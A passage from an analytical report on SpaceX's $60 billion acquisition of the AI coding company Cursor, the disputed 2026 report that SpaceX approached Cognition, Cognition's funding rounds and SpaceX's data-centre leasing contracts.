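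Fortune (2026) similarly called the purchase highly likely on 4 June, because cancelling would be so expensive. SpaceX had just added a sentence to its prospectus warning that it might issue a significant amount of equity in future transactions. Some Wall Street observers took this as a hint that SpaceX would buy Tesla, Musk's car company, but the warning could equally have referred to the Cursor option.

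### From the listing to the closing

SpaceX's shares were due to start trading on 12 June. On 16 June it announced that it was exercising the option, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a notice from Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. SpaceX had used only a few days of its 30-day window. Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026) reported from the regulatory filing that the merger agreement would make Anysphere, Cursor's parent, a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX.

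The prospectus had set out how to turn $60 billion into a number of shares:

number of shares = $60 billion ÷ P

P is the volume-weighted average closing price of SpaceX's Class A shares, which carry one vote each, over the seven trading days before the acquisition closes. Days with heavier trading count for more. If 30 million shares trade on a day that closes at $190 and 10 million on a day that closes at $200, the average is $192.50 rather than $195. This weighting makes it harder for a few trades on a quiet day to move the result. For a closing on 14 August, the seven days ran from 5 to 13 August.

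At the listing price of $135, the formula gives Cursor's owners 444 million shares. At $203.40, the price the news site Parameter (2026) reported after the June announcement, it gives them 295 million, a third fewer. Judging by the offer price and the valuation, SpaceX had about 13.1 billion shares at its listing, so the purchase would give Cursor's owners about 3.3 per cent of the enlarged company at the lower price and 2.2 per cent at the higher price.

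This arrangement fixes the value and lets the number of shares vary. If SpaceX's share price had halved in July, Cursor's owners would still have received $60 billion worth of shares, and the other shareholders would have given up about twice as much of the company. Once the deal closed, Cursor's former owners carried the same risk as other shareholders while they kept the shares.

Little about the competition review is public. Kirkland & Ellis mentioned only "certain closing conditions". US law generally requires companies in a deal of this size to notify the antitrust authorities and wait, normally 30 days, before closing. An in-depth investigation, in which the authorities request more documents, usually takes many months. SpaceX and Cursor closed 59 days after the June announcement, so an in-depth American investigation seems very unlikely. This isn't surprising, because SpaceX sold few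 coding products that competed with Cursor's. A regulator would have found it harder to judge whether SpaceX might favour Cursor over Anthropic, which rents data centres from SpaceX.

After the purchase closed on 14 August, SpaceX had to add Cursor to its balance sheet. Cursor's last published accounts showed $3.1 billion in assets and about $550 million in liabilities, so its net assets covered only about $2.5 billion of the $60 billion price. A buyer must estimate the value of things such as technology and customer relationships, and it records the rest of the price as goodwill. SpaceX had avoided this when it absorbed xAI, because Musk controlled both companies and accounting rules let it carry over the old values. At the end of March, SpaceX had $11.7 billion of goodwill. That total would more than triple if even half of the roughly $57 billion paid above Cursor's net assets became goodwill.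 SpaceX would then have to write some of it off if Cursor did worse than expected.

### Was $60 billion too much?

Two days after the April announcement, PitchBook analyst Granda (2026) argued against the price in *SpaceX x Cursor*. Granda calculated that SpaceX would pay 30 times Cursor's run-rate revenue of $2 billion, and called the deal an admission that xAI was behind. The price was twice the valuation at which investors had bought shares in Cursor in November.

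The multiple had halved to 15 by the time of the sale, because the price was fixed and Cursor's revenue kept growing. But a multiple of revenue makes a company that loses money on each sale look cheaper than it is. If Cursor could raise its gross margin from minus 20 per cent to plus 50 per cent, it would make $2 billion of gross profit a year on $4 billion of revenue, and SpaceX would have paid 30 times that. To bring the figure down to 10, Cursor would also have to triple its revenue while competing with strong products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

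Granda also said that xAI was behind, which seems right as far as developers are concerned, given the collapse in their use of Grok. It is less clear that this counts against the purchase, because a company that is behind has more to gain from buying an established product than one that is ahead, provided its own model and compute can then improve the product.

The argument for the deal is more or less that SpaceX would own the data centres, the models and the product that developers use, and eventually make chips as well. SpaceX described Cursor to investors in much the same way. Asplund compares the deal with SpaceX's history in rockets, where it built its own engines and other parts instead of buying them. Launch costs were about $10,000 a kilogram on its first rocket, and its target for Starship is $10 to $100.

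The comparison with rockets is imperfect because many developers care a great deal about which model writes their code, whereas a satellite operator doesn't care who made the rocket's engine. SpaceX saves money on suppliers only when developers choose Composer or Grok over Claude. It also gives up rent on the compute it provides to Cursor. At the rate Anthropic pays, 50,000 GPUs would bring in about $2.3 billion a year.

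IDC argues instead that Cursor could beat larger companies by concentrating on software. Everything from its training data to its benchmarks is about coding, and SpaceX's compute could let it apply that focus at a much larger scale. Composer 2.5's low cost per task gives this argument some support, but the product that overtook Cursor ran on Claude, a general model. SpaceX also wanted Cursor's help with Grok and with models for general office work, which could dilute Cursor's focus on coding.

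The best defence of the price is probably that SpaceX paid in highly valued shares. At its listing, investors valued SpaceX at about 95 times its 2025 revenue. It gave up 2 or 3 per cent of its shares, depending on their price, for Cursor, whose revenue run-rate was about a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue and higher than that year's revenue for SpaceX's whole AI segment, including X. A buyer paying cash would have found $60 billion very hard to justify on Cursor's results so far, but SpaceX was taking a moderate risk as long as the market kept valuing its shares so highly.

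SpaceX's shares rose 5.6 per cent from the previous day's close to $203.40, adding roughly $140 billion to the company's value, more than twice the price of Cursor. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the purchase, because the shares had traded for less than a week and could have moved for many reasons, and anyone who had read the prospectus already expected the deal.

The price was also based on the assumption that Cursor would keep its customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 used Cursor, according to Futurum, and many of them valued being able to switch between models. Futurum warned in April that these customers faced about six months of uncertainty over who their supplier was, whether it would stay neutral between models, and where their data would go.

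## 19 August 2026: the report and the two denials

Bloomberg reported on Wednesday 19 August, five days after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, that SpaceX had also tried to buy Cognition. Rebecca Torrence, one of the three reporters on the story, posted the scoop on X: "SpaceX tried to acquire Cognition." Wu quoted her post and denied it, and Musk backed him. The denials also conflict with a less noticed part of the story, which concerns SpaceX's compute.

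### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg relied on people who asked for anonymity because the information was not public. *600亿美元吞下Cursor之后，SpaceX欲吞下彼得·蒂尔支持的Cognition! 马斯克剑指万亿美元AI帝国* (2026), a Chinese retelling published by 金融界 the next morning, gives the fullest account of who told Bloomberg what. People familiar with the matter said that SpaceX had recently contacted Cognition to explore a possible acquisition. Only one person said that Cognition did not engage with the proposal. The same person apparently also said that the companies were still discussing ways to work together, which might include Cognition using SpaceX's compute, though the Chinese wording could attribute this to several people. Neither company had answered Bloomberg's requests for comment.

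None of the detailed retellings gives a price or identifies who made or received the approach. These details matter because "approach" can mean anything from a formal written offer to a question over dinner.

The retellings also differ on whether the two companies ever discussed a sale. 中财网's *SpaceX收购AI编码公司Cognition传闻遭否认* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that acquisition talks had stopped, which implies that they had started. In the other version, Cognition did not engage, so there were hardly any talks to stop. That version is probably closer to what Bloomberg published, since The Next Web also has it and 中财网 is careless elsewhere (it says xAI, not SpaceX, went public in June). Either way, Bloomberg's sources did not describe an ongoing negotiation.

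### What Wu and Musk denied

Wu (2026) wrote "This is not true", said he respected the SpaceX team, and added that Cognition was "not for sale and we haven't been talking". In a reply quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Sought to Buy AI Startup Cognition*, Musk called Wu's statement accurate and said SpaceX had not talked with Cognition about "anything except making sure Grok works well for their needs".

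| Claim | Bloomberg's sources | Wu | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX approached Cognition about buying it | Yes, recently | "This is not true" | Supports Wu |
| Cognition engaged with the approach | No | No talks | No talks except about Grok |
| The companies were discussing cooperation | Yes | No, if taken literally | Only on making Grok work for Cognition |
| Cooperation might include SpaceX's compute | Yes | No, if taken literally | No |

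The Next Web called Bloomberg's account and Wu's "close but not identical", which understates the difference. It quoted Wu as saying that Cognition was not for sale and had not been talking, but left out "This is not true", which denied the approach itself. The two accounts agree only that Cognition was not negotiating a sale.

They also disagree about compute, where Musk's wording is more explicit. If the companies had discussed renting processors to Cognition, his statement was false whether or not SpaceX ever wanted to buy it. Taken literally, Musk's statement also conflicts with Wu's, because it denied any conversations, including the ones about Grok that Wu mentioned.

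### Could both accounts be true?

Wu may have meant only that the companies had not been talking about a sale. Musk's exception for Grok is good evidence for this reading, since it shows that they had some contact. Wu's denial would then be consistent with talks about cooperation, even about compute, but this reading doesn't reconcile Musk's statement with such talks. Perhaps someone with second-hand knowledge heard about the Grok conversations and described them as talks about compute, since a company that uses Grok through SpaceX's servers uses SpaceX's processors. No reporting supports that guess.

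SpaceX may also have made an enquiry that nobody at Cognition answered. The companies would then not have talked about a sale, and this fits well with the one source's statement that Cognition did not engage. It is harder to reconcile with Wu's reply, "This is not true", to a post which said that SpaceX "tried to acquire" his company. He may have felt that one unanswered enquiry fell well short of that. But most readers would take his denial to cover an enquiry as well, so in that case it was at best misleading.

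The approach could also have gone through a banker or an investor. Cognition was raising money that August, so investors were discussing what it was worth, and some had ties to both companies. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, backs Cognition and has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2008. The investors that Cognition listed in September also include Valor, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, has long been a SpaceX director. Without Wu or Musk knowing, an investor could have asked whether Cognition would consider an offer, in which case both denials could be sincere. This would explain more than the other possibilities, but it has the least evidence. No published account describes such a route, and large venture firms have stakes in so many AI companies that the overlap is weak evidence.

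Musk's account still conflicts with that of Bloomberg's sources over compute. Someone was wrong about that or described the Grok conversations very loosely.

### The five days

The Next Web's headline and opening summary both placed the approach five days after the Cursor purchase closed, but Bloomberg does not seem to have dated it. 金融界 wrote only that it happened "recently". Torrence's post placed it "on the heels of" the $60 billion Cursor deal, which could refer to the April option, the June decision to buy or the August closing.

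If SpaceX did approach Cognition, it seems more likely to have done so before the closing than after. The closing fell on a Friday and Bloomberg's report on the following Wednesday. Three working days and a weekend are barely enough time for SpaceX to contact Cognition, for Cognition to leave the proposal alone long enough that someone could describe it as not engaging, and for Bloomberg to hear of this, check it and ask both companies for comment.

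The date affects what the approach would mean. The Next Web argued that trying to buy a second coding company so quickly "says something about the first", implying that SpaceX was already dissatisfied with Cursor. That inference is much weaker if the approach came in June or July, when SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. An approach that early would instead raise a question about competition, because SpaceX would have been trying to buy a direct rival of Cursor while still waiting to complete the Cursor purchase. Any regulator reviewing the first deal would have wanted to know about the second.

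### How the story changed as it spread

Dina (2026) repeated the misdating three months later in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*, writing for The Next Web that SpaceX had reportedly approached Cognition days after the Cursor deal closed. The Korean business paper Herald Business got the timing right on the first day, when 이 (2026) wrote in *스페이스X, AI 코딩 코그니션 인수 타진했다 거절당해…협력 논의는 계속* that the report had come days after the closing. But the headline describes SpaceX as having been turned down, which is a stronger claim than "did not engage", since a company can fail to engage by never replying.

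Wallstreetcn's *Musk Seeks Breakthrough in AI Coding* (2026) went further, reporting that SpaceX had launched a "takeover bid" and that Wu had issued a "firm rejection". A bid normally includes a price, but Bloomberg's sources seem not to have mentioned one. Wallstreetcn also reversed the meaning of Wu's post by calling it a rejection, which implies that SpaceX had made the approach Wu denied.

Translations changed his words in smaller ways. Both 金融界 and 凤凰网 have Wu saying, in Chinese, that the company had not been holding "related negotiations". This is the narrow reading of "talking", and it is consistent with continuing discussions about compute. 이 used the broad reading, and has Wu saying in Korean that the companies had never had a conversation. All three left out "This is not true". They also left out Musk's reply, the more specific of the two denials, as did The Next Web and 中财网.

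Readers on X added a note to Torrence's post, quoting Wu's denial and linking to it. The note was useful for showing that Wu disputed the story, but it offered no independent evidence, so it did not make the denial more credible.

Bloomberg's response to the denials is less clear. On 21 August, 凤凰网 repeated the sources' claims alongside Wu's denial, and on 21 November Dina still cited the approach as reported. Neither mentions a correction, a retraction or a statement by Bloomberg defending the story. If Bloomberg did leave the story uncorrected, that makes it only slightly more credible, since publishers rarely withdraw an anonymously sourced report just because its subjects deny it.

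### Who had reason to say what

SpaceX had a plausible motive for an approach. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), summarising an article in The Information based on five anonymous insiders, reports that Musk spoke to Cursor's staff around 15 August, apparently for the first time, and told them that his AI company had "fallen behind". Cognition also had the large business customers that SpaceX lacked. But SpaceX would probably have paid in shares, which had fallen from $203.40 in mid-June to $138.40 before the market opened on 20 August, according to Benzinga. At the August price, a $40 billion purchase would have required about 289 million shares, compared with 197 million in June.

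Talks about compute would have made sense for both companies even without a purchase. 金融界 notes that SpaceX's computing capacity had grown from 1 gigawatt in the first quarter to 1.4 gigawatts, and that it planned to exceed 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. SpaceX needed customers for some of that capacity, and Cognition needed processors to train its SWE models and run Devin. This part of Bloomberg's story is therefore believable on its face, although Musk's statement contradicts it.

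Musk had reasons to deny the story whether or not it was true. An attempt to buy Cognition would have unsettled the Cursor employees he had just acquired, and a failed one would have been embarrassing. But he was now running a listed company, and American securities law penalises misleading statements about mergers. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied merger talks while holding them, the Supreme Court ruled that whether such talks matter to investors depends on how likely the deal is and how large it would be relative to the company. An unanswered approach to a company worth about 2 per cent of SpaceX would probably not matter much under that test, so the law gave Musk only a modest reason to be careful.

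Wu's motives are more mixed. A week before the report, 钛媒体's *AI初创企业Cognition开启新一轮融资谈判，估值目标直指400亿美元* described early talks with investors at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and noted that Cognition might still decide not to raise money. Investors who expect a company to grow for years may not want to hear that it is about to be sold. In May, Wu told Bloomberg that the $1 billion he had just raised let Cognition "stay independent", and 凤凰网 reports that he had also told investors he did not intend to sell. These statements make it easy to believe that he would have ignored an approach, but they are weaker evidence that none came, because buyers do approach companies that are not for sale.

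He also had to think of customers and suppliers. Any company that sold access to several makers' models could see the danger of appearing close to SpaceX, which gave him a reason to deny even talks about compute. He could not have known it then, but nine days later OpenAI announced its withdrawal from Cursor, citing its experience of Musk's companies violating contracts.

The rumour could also have helped Cognition. Investors may hurry to fund a company if they hear that a buyer with SpaceX's resources is interested in it. An existing investor would therefore have had a reason to leak a true or exaggerated account of that interest during a funding round. Three weeks after the report, Cognition raised money at a valuation of $48 billion, well above the $40 billion first discussed. The increase doesn't show that the report had any effect, because the funding talks had already begun and Cognition's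 revenue was growing fast.

### How reliable are the sources and the denials?

Bloomberg's anonymous sources have a fairly good record on these two companies. In May, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX intended to buy Cursor, probably in July, and would owe it $10 billion otherwise. SpaceX did buy Cursor, and the prospectus of 1 June confirmed the size of the fees. The report was wrong about the timing, since SpaceX committed to the deal in June and closed it in August.

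Torrence did well on Cognition too. On 20 November she reported, again citing anonymous sources, that it was in talks to raise $2 billion or more at a valuation of $75 billion. Thirteen days later Cognition announced that it had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. Two of the five investors she had named, Avenir and Lightspeed, were among those leading the round. As Dina notes, Cognition had not responded to Torrence's request for comment on the November story, so its silence before the August report is little evidence for or against that report.

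This record supports the August report, but only to a limited extent. Dozens of people know about a funding round, and a public announcement usually follows that shows whether the reporter was right. Far fewer people would know about an approach that went nowhere, and it would not be announced. Bloomberg's sources may also not have been independent, since two people could have heard about the approach from the same banker.

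Musk has denied reports about deals before. On 31 July 2024 he denied a report by The Information that xAI was considering buying the chatbot company Character.AI, according to Reuters' *Musk denies report xAI is considering acquiring Character.AI* (2024). Two days later Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. xAI never bought the company, but companies consider many purchases that they don't make, so this doesn't show whether the report was true. Likewise, the absence of a deal with Cognition would not show whether SpaceX had approached it.

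A denial from December 2025 is more informative. News outlets had reported that SpaceX was preparing a share sale that would value it at $800 billion. Musk responded in a post that it was "not accurate" that SpaceX was "raising money at $800B", and added that the company bought back shares twice a year so that employees and investors could sell some (Reuters, *Musk denies $800b SpaceX valuation reports*, 2025). Within a week, SpaceX's finance chief told shareholders about such a sale, at $421 a share, which valued the company at about $800 billion. Musk was right that SpaceX was not raising new money, since the proceeds went to the people selling their shares. But the reported valuation was correct, and anyone who thought his post denied it was misled.

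Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but the second is a good reason to read Musk's reply about Cognition closely. He said there were no conversations about anything but Grok, which doesn't rule out an approach that nobody answered. Wu denied the approach outright, and Musk endorsed that denial without repeating it.

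## Cognition from 2024 to December 2026: what a buyer would have got and why it could refuse

If SpaceX did approach Cognition in the summer of 2026, it was trying to buy a company whose revenue was doubling roughly every four months and whose investors kept offering it more money. Two years earlier, many programmers had known Cognition mainly for a product demonstration they considered misleading.

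### Devin since March 2024

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition in 2023, according to *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), though the company dates its start to January 2024 (Cognition, 2026). In March 2024 they presented Devin as the first AI software engineer. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86 per cent of a sample of real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench, against 1.96 per cent for the best earlier model working without help.

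The launch demonstration showed Devin working on a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. In a widely watched video, the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs argued that Cognition had overstated what the agent accomplished. *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that this criticism made developers more sceptical of the company's benchmark claims too.

Early customers paid $500 a month for Devin. 虎嗅网's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026) describes an outside test in which Devin completed only 3 of 20 real engineering tasks. Nobody could predict which tasks it would fail, so a developer had to check all of its work, which could cancel out the time saved.

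Sales grew anyway. Sacra's *Cognition* puts Devin's annualised revenue at $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025, with most of the growth coming from individual developers and small teams. Cognition had cut Devin's entry price to $20 by then. The models available to Devin were also improving fast, which probably helped sales at least as much as anything Cognition did.

By May 2026, Cognition was presenting Devin as a tool for the chores programmers dislike and no longer as a replacement for programmers, according to 虎嗅网. Its ambitions have since grown again. In its December announcement, Cognition describes agents that act as "a team of coworkers" and reports that about a fifth of Devin sessions now involve security work. It also has a feature that starts investigating when a customer's software breaks down.

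The best sign that Devin now works is probably the number of its code changes that users merge into their software. Cognition reports that this number rose 95 per cent between the September and December funding rounds. Run-rate revenue rose about 56 per cent, so revenue per merged change fell by roughly a fifth. Customers may be getting more for their money, since Cognition also made sessions up to 40 per cent more cost-efficient. Alternatively, Windsurf, which is included in total revenue, may have grown more slowly than Devin.

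Devin committed about 90 per cent of the code that Cognition's own engineers submitted in May. This figure is less convincing because, as The Next Web's *Cognition’s valuation doubled in 15 weeks* points out, a company that sells automated engineering is the easiest customer for it.

### The Windsurf purchase

Cognition got its code editor, Windsurf, because two larger companies' plans for the business left most of it without an owner. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the sale never closed. In June, while the sale was pending, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look for other ways to supply Claude, which many of its users wanted.

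OpenAI's bid for Windsurf collapsed in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license its technology and hire its chief executive, another founder and some of its researchers. Days later Cognition agreed to buy the rest. According to 虎嗅网, that included the editor, the intellectual property, more than 350 business customers and most of the staff. The purchase more than doubled Cognition's annualised revenue, and the two companies' combined revenue from business customers grew by over 30 per cent in the next seven weeks. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude because Cognition was a customer rather than a rival maker of leading models.

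Three weeks after the purchase, Cognition laid off 30 people, Riley writes, citing TechCrunch. It offered the remaining 200 or so a choice between leaving with nine months' salary and staying to work six days and at least 80 hours a week. Musk had given Twitter's employees a similar ultimatum in 2022, with less generous severance.

### What SpaceX would have gained, and what it already had

By August 2026 SpaceX owned Cursor, so it had little use for a second editor. It could have kept both Cursor and Windsurf and paid for much of the same work twice, or closed Windsurf and risked losing Windsurf's customers to a competitor. Cursor's and Cognition's models overlapped too, since both companies had built recent ones on open Chinese models. Cursor also had agents that worked on remote machines, as Devin does.

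Devin itself would have added more, because Cognition had designed it as an agent from the start. SpaceX could also have trained on customers' verdicts on Devin's finished jobs, but only where their contracts allowed it.

The customers were probably worth more to SpaceX than the technology. Besides Citi, Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace, the customers Cognition listed with its May round included Goldman Sachs, Dell, Santander, the US Army and the US Navy. 凤凰网 suggests that such relationships could have helped SpaceXAI reach more businesses. These relationships take time to build, because a bank has to be sure that an outside agent can change its code safely. Cognition's engineers work alongside its customers' engineers, and to do more of this the company opened six offices in a year, from Washington to Singapore.

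More than half of the Fortune 500 already used Cursor, so SpaceX probably had a way into many of Cognition's customers. But Cognition had a deeper relationship with some of them. Cursor can spread through a company one developer at a time, whereas Citi deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers.

SpaceX would also have gained a team experienced in training and selling agents, if the team stayed. Cognition's three founders had won five gold medals between them at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. But Google had hired the people it most wanted from Windsurf without buying the company, and SpaceX could have tried the same approach first if it mainly wanted the staff.

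### Why Cognition could refuse

Cognition is privately held, so SpaceX could not have bought it on the stock market against its management's wishes. SpaceX would have needed Cognition's board and enough shareholders to agree, and neither group had much reason to hurry.

Investors had put more than $1 billion into Cognition in May at a valuation of $26 billion. Lux Capital, General Catalyst and 8VC led the round, according to Cognition's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* called Wu's remark about staying independent pointed, coming a month after SpaceX had secured its option on Cursor, and added that Cognition might make more acquisitions.

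Cognition also marketed its independence. It calls itself an "independent agent lab", and in its September announcement it says it can combine the models best suited to a job, including its own, without tying customers to one provider. A sale to SpaceX would have put this at risk. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access to its models because of a pending sale, and Cognition now owned Windsurf, so Wu knew that even a rumoured sale could lead a provider to restrict access.

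The later dispute between OpenAI and Cursor suggests that the danger was real but perhaps survivable. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models in late August, Cursor responded that those models made up a tiny part of its business, according to The Information. Cursor had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the claim is plausible for a product whose growth had relied on Claude. Losing Anthropic's models would have been much worse for either Cursor or Cognition.

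Price was probably the biggest obstacle. If Cognition's run-rate revenue grew steadily between the May and September rounds, it was about $800 million in mid-August. SpaceX completed the Cursor purchase at 15 times revenue, a multiple that would have made Cognition worth $12 billion, less than half its May valuation. Even at 30 times revenue, Cursor's multiple when the price was set in April, Cognition would have been worth only $24 billion, and investors were already discussing a valuation of $40 billion.

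SpaceX could have afforded to pay $40 billion in shares, or about 2 per cent of SpaceX at its August share price. But Cognition would have added revenue equal to about 4 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 sales, whereas Cursor added about 20 per cent in exchange for about 3 per cent of SpaceX.

Refusing has paid off so far, though only on paper. A shareholder who owned 1 per cent of Cognition in August would have received $400 million from a $40 billion sale. The two later funding rounds diluted that holding to about 0.92 per cent, but it was worth roughly $720 million at December's valuation. The shareholder can't necessarily sell at that price.

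### The 2026 rounds and the sale of Cursor

Cognition's valuation rose from $4 billion early in 2025 to $10.2 billion that September, when the company raised roughly $400 million, according to Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025). Most of the increase since then has come from revenue.

| Deal | Price of the whole company ($bn) | Run-rate revenue ($bn) | Price divided by run-rate |
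|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, May 2026 | 26 | 0.492 | 53 |
| Cognition, 8 September | 48 | almost 0.9 | 53 |
| Cognition, 3 December | 78 | over 1.4 | 56 |
| Cursor, price set in April | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Cursor, by the time of the sale | 60 | about 4 | 15 |

Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, both new investors, led the September round. Run-rate revenue passed $1 billion on 25 September, and by late October Cognition had offers at $70 billion to $80 billion, Dina writes, citing Business Insider. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* that the December valuation includes the new money. Leaving out the $3 billion is fairer, because a buyer gets a company's cash along with its business, and it lowers the multiple to about 54. The same adjustment hardly changes Cursor's multiple of 15.

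Cursor's price was fixed in April, so the fairest comparison is between its multiple of 30 and Cognition's multiple of 53 in May. The gap is still wide, and faster growth doesn't explain it, because Cursor's run-rate doubled between April and the completed sale, at least as fast as Cognition's grew over the summer.

Part of the explanation may be that Cursor lost money serving its customers. Investors may have seen a better gross margin at Cognition, but this is a guess, because Cognition has not published one. Cognition also had large business contracts, which investors tend to value more than monthly subscriptions that a developer can easily cancel.

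The rest may come from what each buyer got. Investors in a funding round usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything in a sale. Cognition's terms aren't public, but under the usual terms an investor who paid in at $48 billion would lose nothing if the company later sold for $15 billion. SpaceX had no such protection when it bought all of Cursor. A funding-round valuation is therefore a poor guide to what anyone would pay for the whole company, and Cognition's 53 probably overstates the difference between the two businesses.

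### The sceptics and the investors

Dina reported in November that Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI spending, had asked on X "why does this company need $5bn". The question is reasonable, because Cognition raised more than $6 billion in its three 2026 rounds, according to *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* (Rojas, 2026). That is more than four times its annual revenue, even at December's rate.

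The revenue figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Cognition publishes them unaudited, and a single strong month can raise a run-rate. The Next Web adds that revenue from a few very large contracts would be less secure than the same amount from thousands of customers, and Cognition hasn't disclosed how concentrated its revenue is. The Next Web also describes Nvidia as both an investor in the September round and a customer, which would make the revenue harder to judge. But Nvidia isn't among the more than 30 investors Cognition listed, so that objection may rest on a mistake.

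Customers could also start to spend less. Large companies are capping employees' use of AI, switching to cheaper models and sending only the hardest requests to expensive ones, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as much AI as possible.) This hurts any company that charges by usage. It may hurt Cognition less than most, because a product that can choose between models can send easy work to cheap ones, which may appeal to customers who want to save money.

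Investors justify the valuation mainly by the size of the market. "We think it's the largest market of AI," said Andrew Sugrue, a founding partner of Avenir, which has put about $1 billion into Cognition, according to Stanciuc. That investment gives Sugrue an interest in saying so. A better argument is that the valuation stayed at about the same multiple of revenue while revenue nearly tripled, so investors were mostly paying for growth that had already happened.

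In September The Next Web suggested that the next round would show discipline if the multiple stayed flat, but not if it rose while growth slowed. By December the multiple had risen from 53 to 56 and growth had slowed from about 19 per cent a month to 17, so Cognition strictly failed that test. But the changes are too small to mean much when the company gives its revenue only as "almost" $900 million and "over" $1.4 billion.

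Whether $78 billion is too much depends on how long the growth lasts. If the December investors want to double their money, and a more mature Cognition would be worth ten times its revenue, it would need revenue of about $15.6 billion a year. That is eleven times its current rate and a little more than Claude Code's run-rate in June. Cognition would get there in 15 months if it grew 17 per cent a month, but at 5 per cent it would take four years, with Anthropic and OpenAI competing for the same customers throughout. The investors could be right, but they need Cognition to become one of the largest companies in its market.

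### Cash, compute and SpaceX

Cognition said in September 2025 that its total net burn, the amount by which its spending had exceeded its income since it was founded, was under $20 million. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported in 2026 that the growing company was now using up cash quickly, even as surging revenue at Cognition and similar firms reassured investors that start-ups could survive competition from Anthropic and OpenAI.

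On a rough calculation, growth itself could use up the money. If Cognition had Cursor's estimated gross margin of minus 20 per cent, it would lose $280 million a year on serving customers at its December run-rate, and $6 billion would cover that for more than 20 years. But if revenue kept growing by 17 per cent a month, the run-rate would reach about $9 billion within a year, and at the same margin Cognition would lose $1.8 billion a year before salaries or training. Its real margin may be much better, so the example shows only that a fast-growing company can need billions even if its current losses are small by comparison. That is one possible answer to Zitron.

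SpaceX had the most to offer Cognition in compute. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* describes Cognition working with several labs' models. This lets it switch suppliers, but it still has to pay them. Its own models could lower that bill, but only if it can get the processors to train and run them. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, the whole $3 billion Cognition raised in December would rent about 65,000 GPUs for a year. That is plenty for improving an existing open model, but much less than the leading labs use.

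Cognition didn't have to sell itself to get this capacity, because it could rent it from SpaceX or another supplier. Bloomberg's sources said in August that the companies were discussing such an arrangement, while Musk acknowledged only conversations about Grok. Cognition mentioned neither a compute contract with SpaceX nor an agreement on Grok in its announcements of 8 September, 25 September and 3 December. This is weak evidence that no deal exists, because Cognition didn't name any other compute supplier in them either, and it could add Grok to the models it uses without a public agreement.

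## May to October 2026: SpaceX rents out its data centres

SpaceX signed cloud services agreements with Anthropic in May 2026 and with Google and the start-up Reflection AI in June. Under such agreements, a customer pays to use a data centre's capacity without owning it. Cognition would have joined these few very large customers if it had rented processors from SpaceX in August.

### Why SpaceX had room to spare

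xAI built Colossus and Colossus II for Grok, and it built them fast. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a June amendment to its share prospectus, the first cluster at Colossus came online in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91. An ordinary 100-megawatt data centre takes about two years. Total capacity grew from 400 megawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later, as SpaceX (2026) told investors in August.

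Demand for Grok did not grow to match, at least among developers. SpaceX was still training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, but it told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers. A PitchBook analysis published by Morningstar, *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, described the Anthropic deal as "monetizing dormant capacity". That seems right, since Anthropic and Google together rented about 435,000 GPUs, roughly 60 per cent of the 700,000 or more that Asplund expects the two sites to hold.

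### The contracts

| Customer | Agreed | Full monthly fee | Term | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 May | $1.25bn | To May 2029 | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at both sites |
| Google | 5 June | $920m | October 2026 to June 2029 | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Reflection AI | June | $150m | July 2026 to end of 2029 | Nvidia GB300 systems at Colossus II |
| Undisclosed | July | About $1.1bn on average | Six months from October 2026 | Undisclosed |
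| Undisclosed | September | $1.11bn | From December 2026 | Undisclosed |

Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought its capacity online. After the first three months, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection's contract has the same exit terms.

If SpaceX did not provide the chips by 30 September, Google could end its contract after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) (the $38.7 billion is in Singapore dollars). Google could instead keep the contract, take fewer chips and pay proportionately less. From January 2027, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

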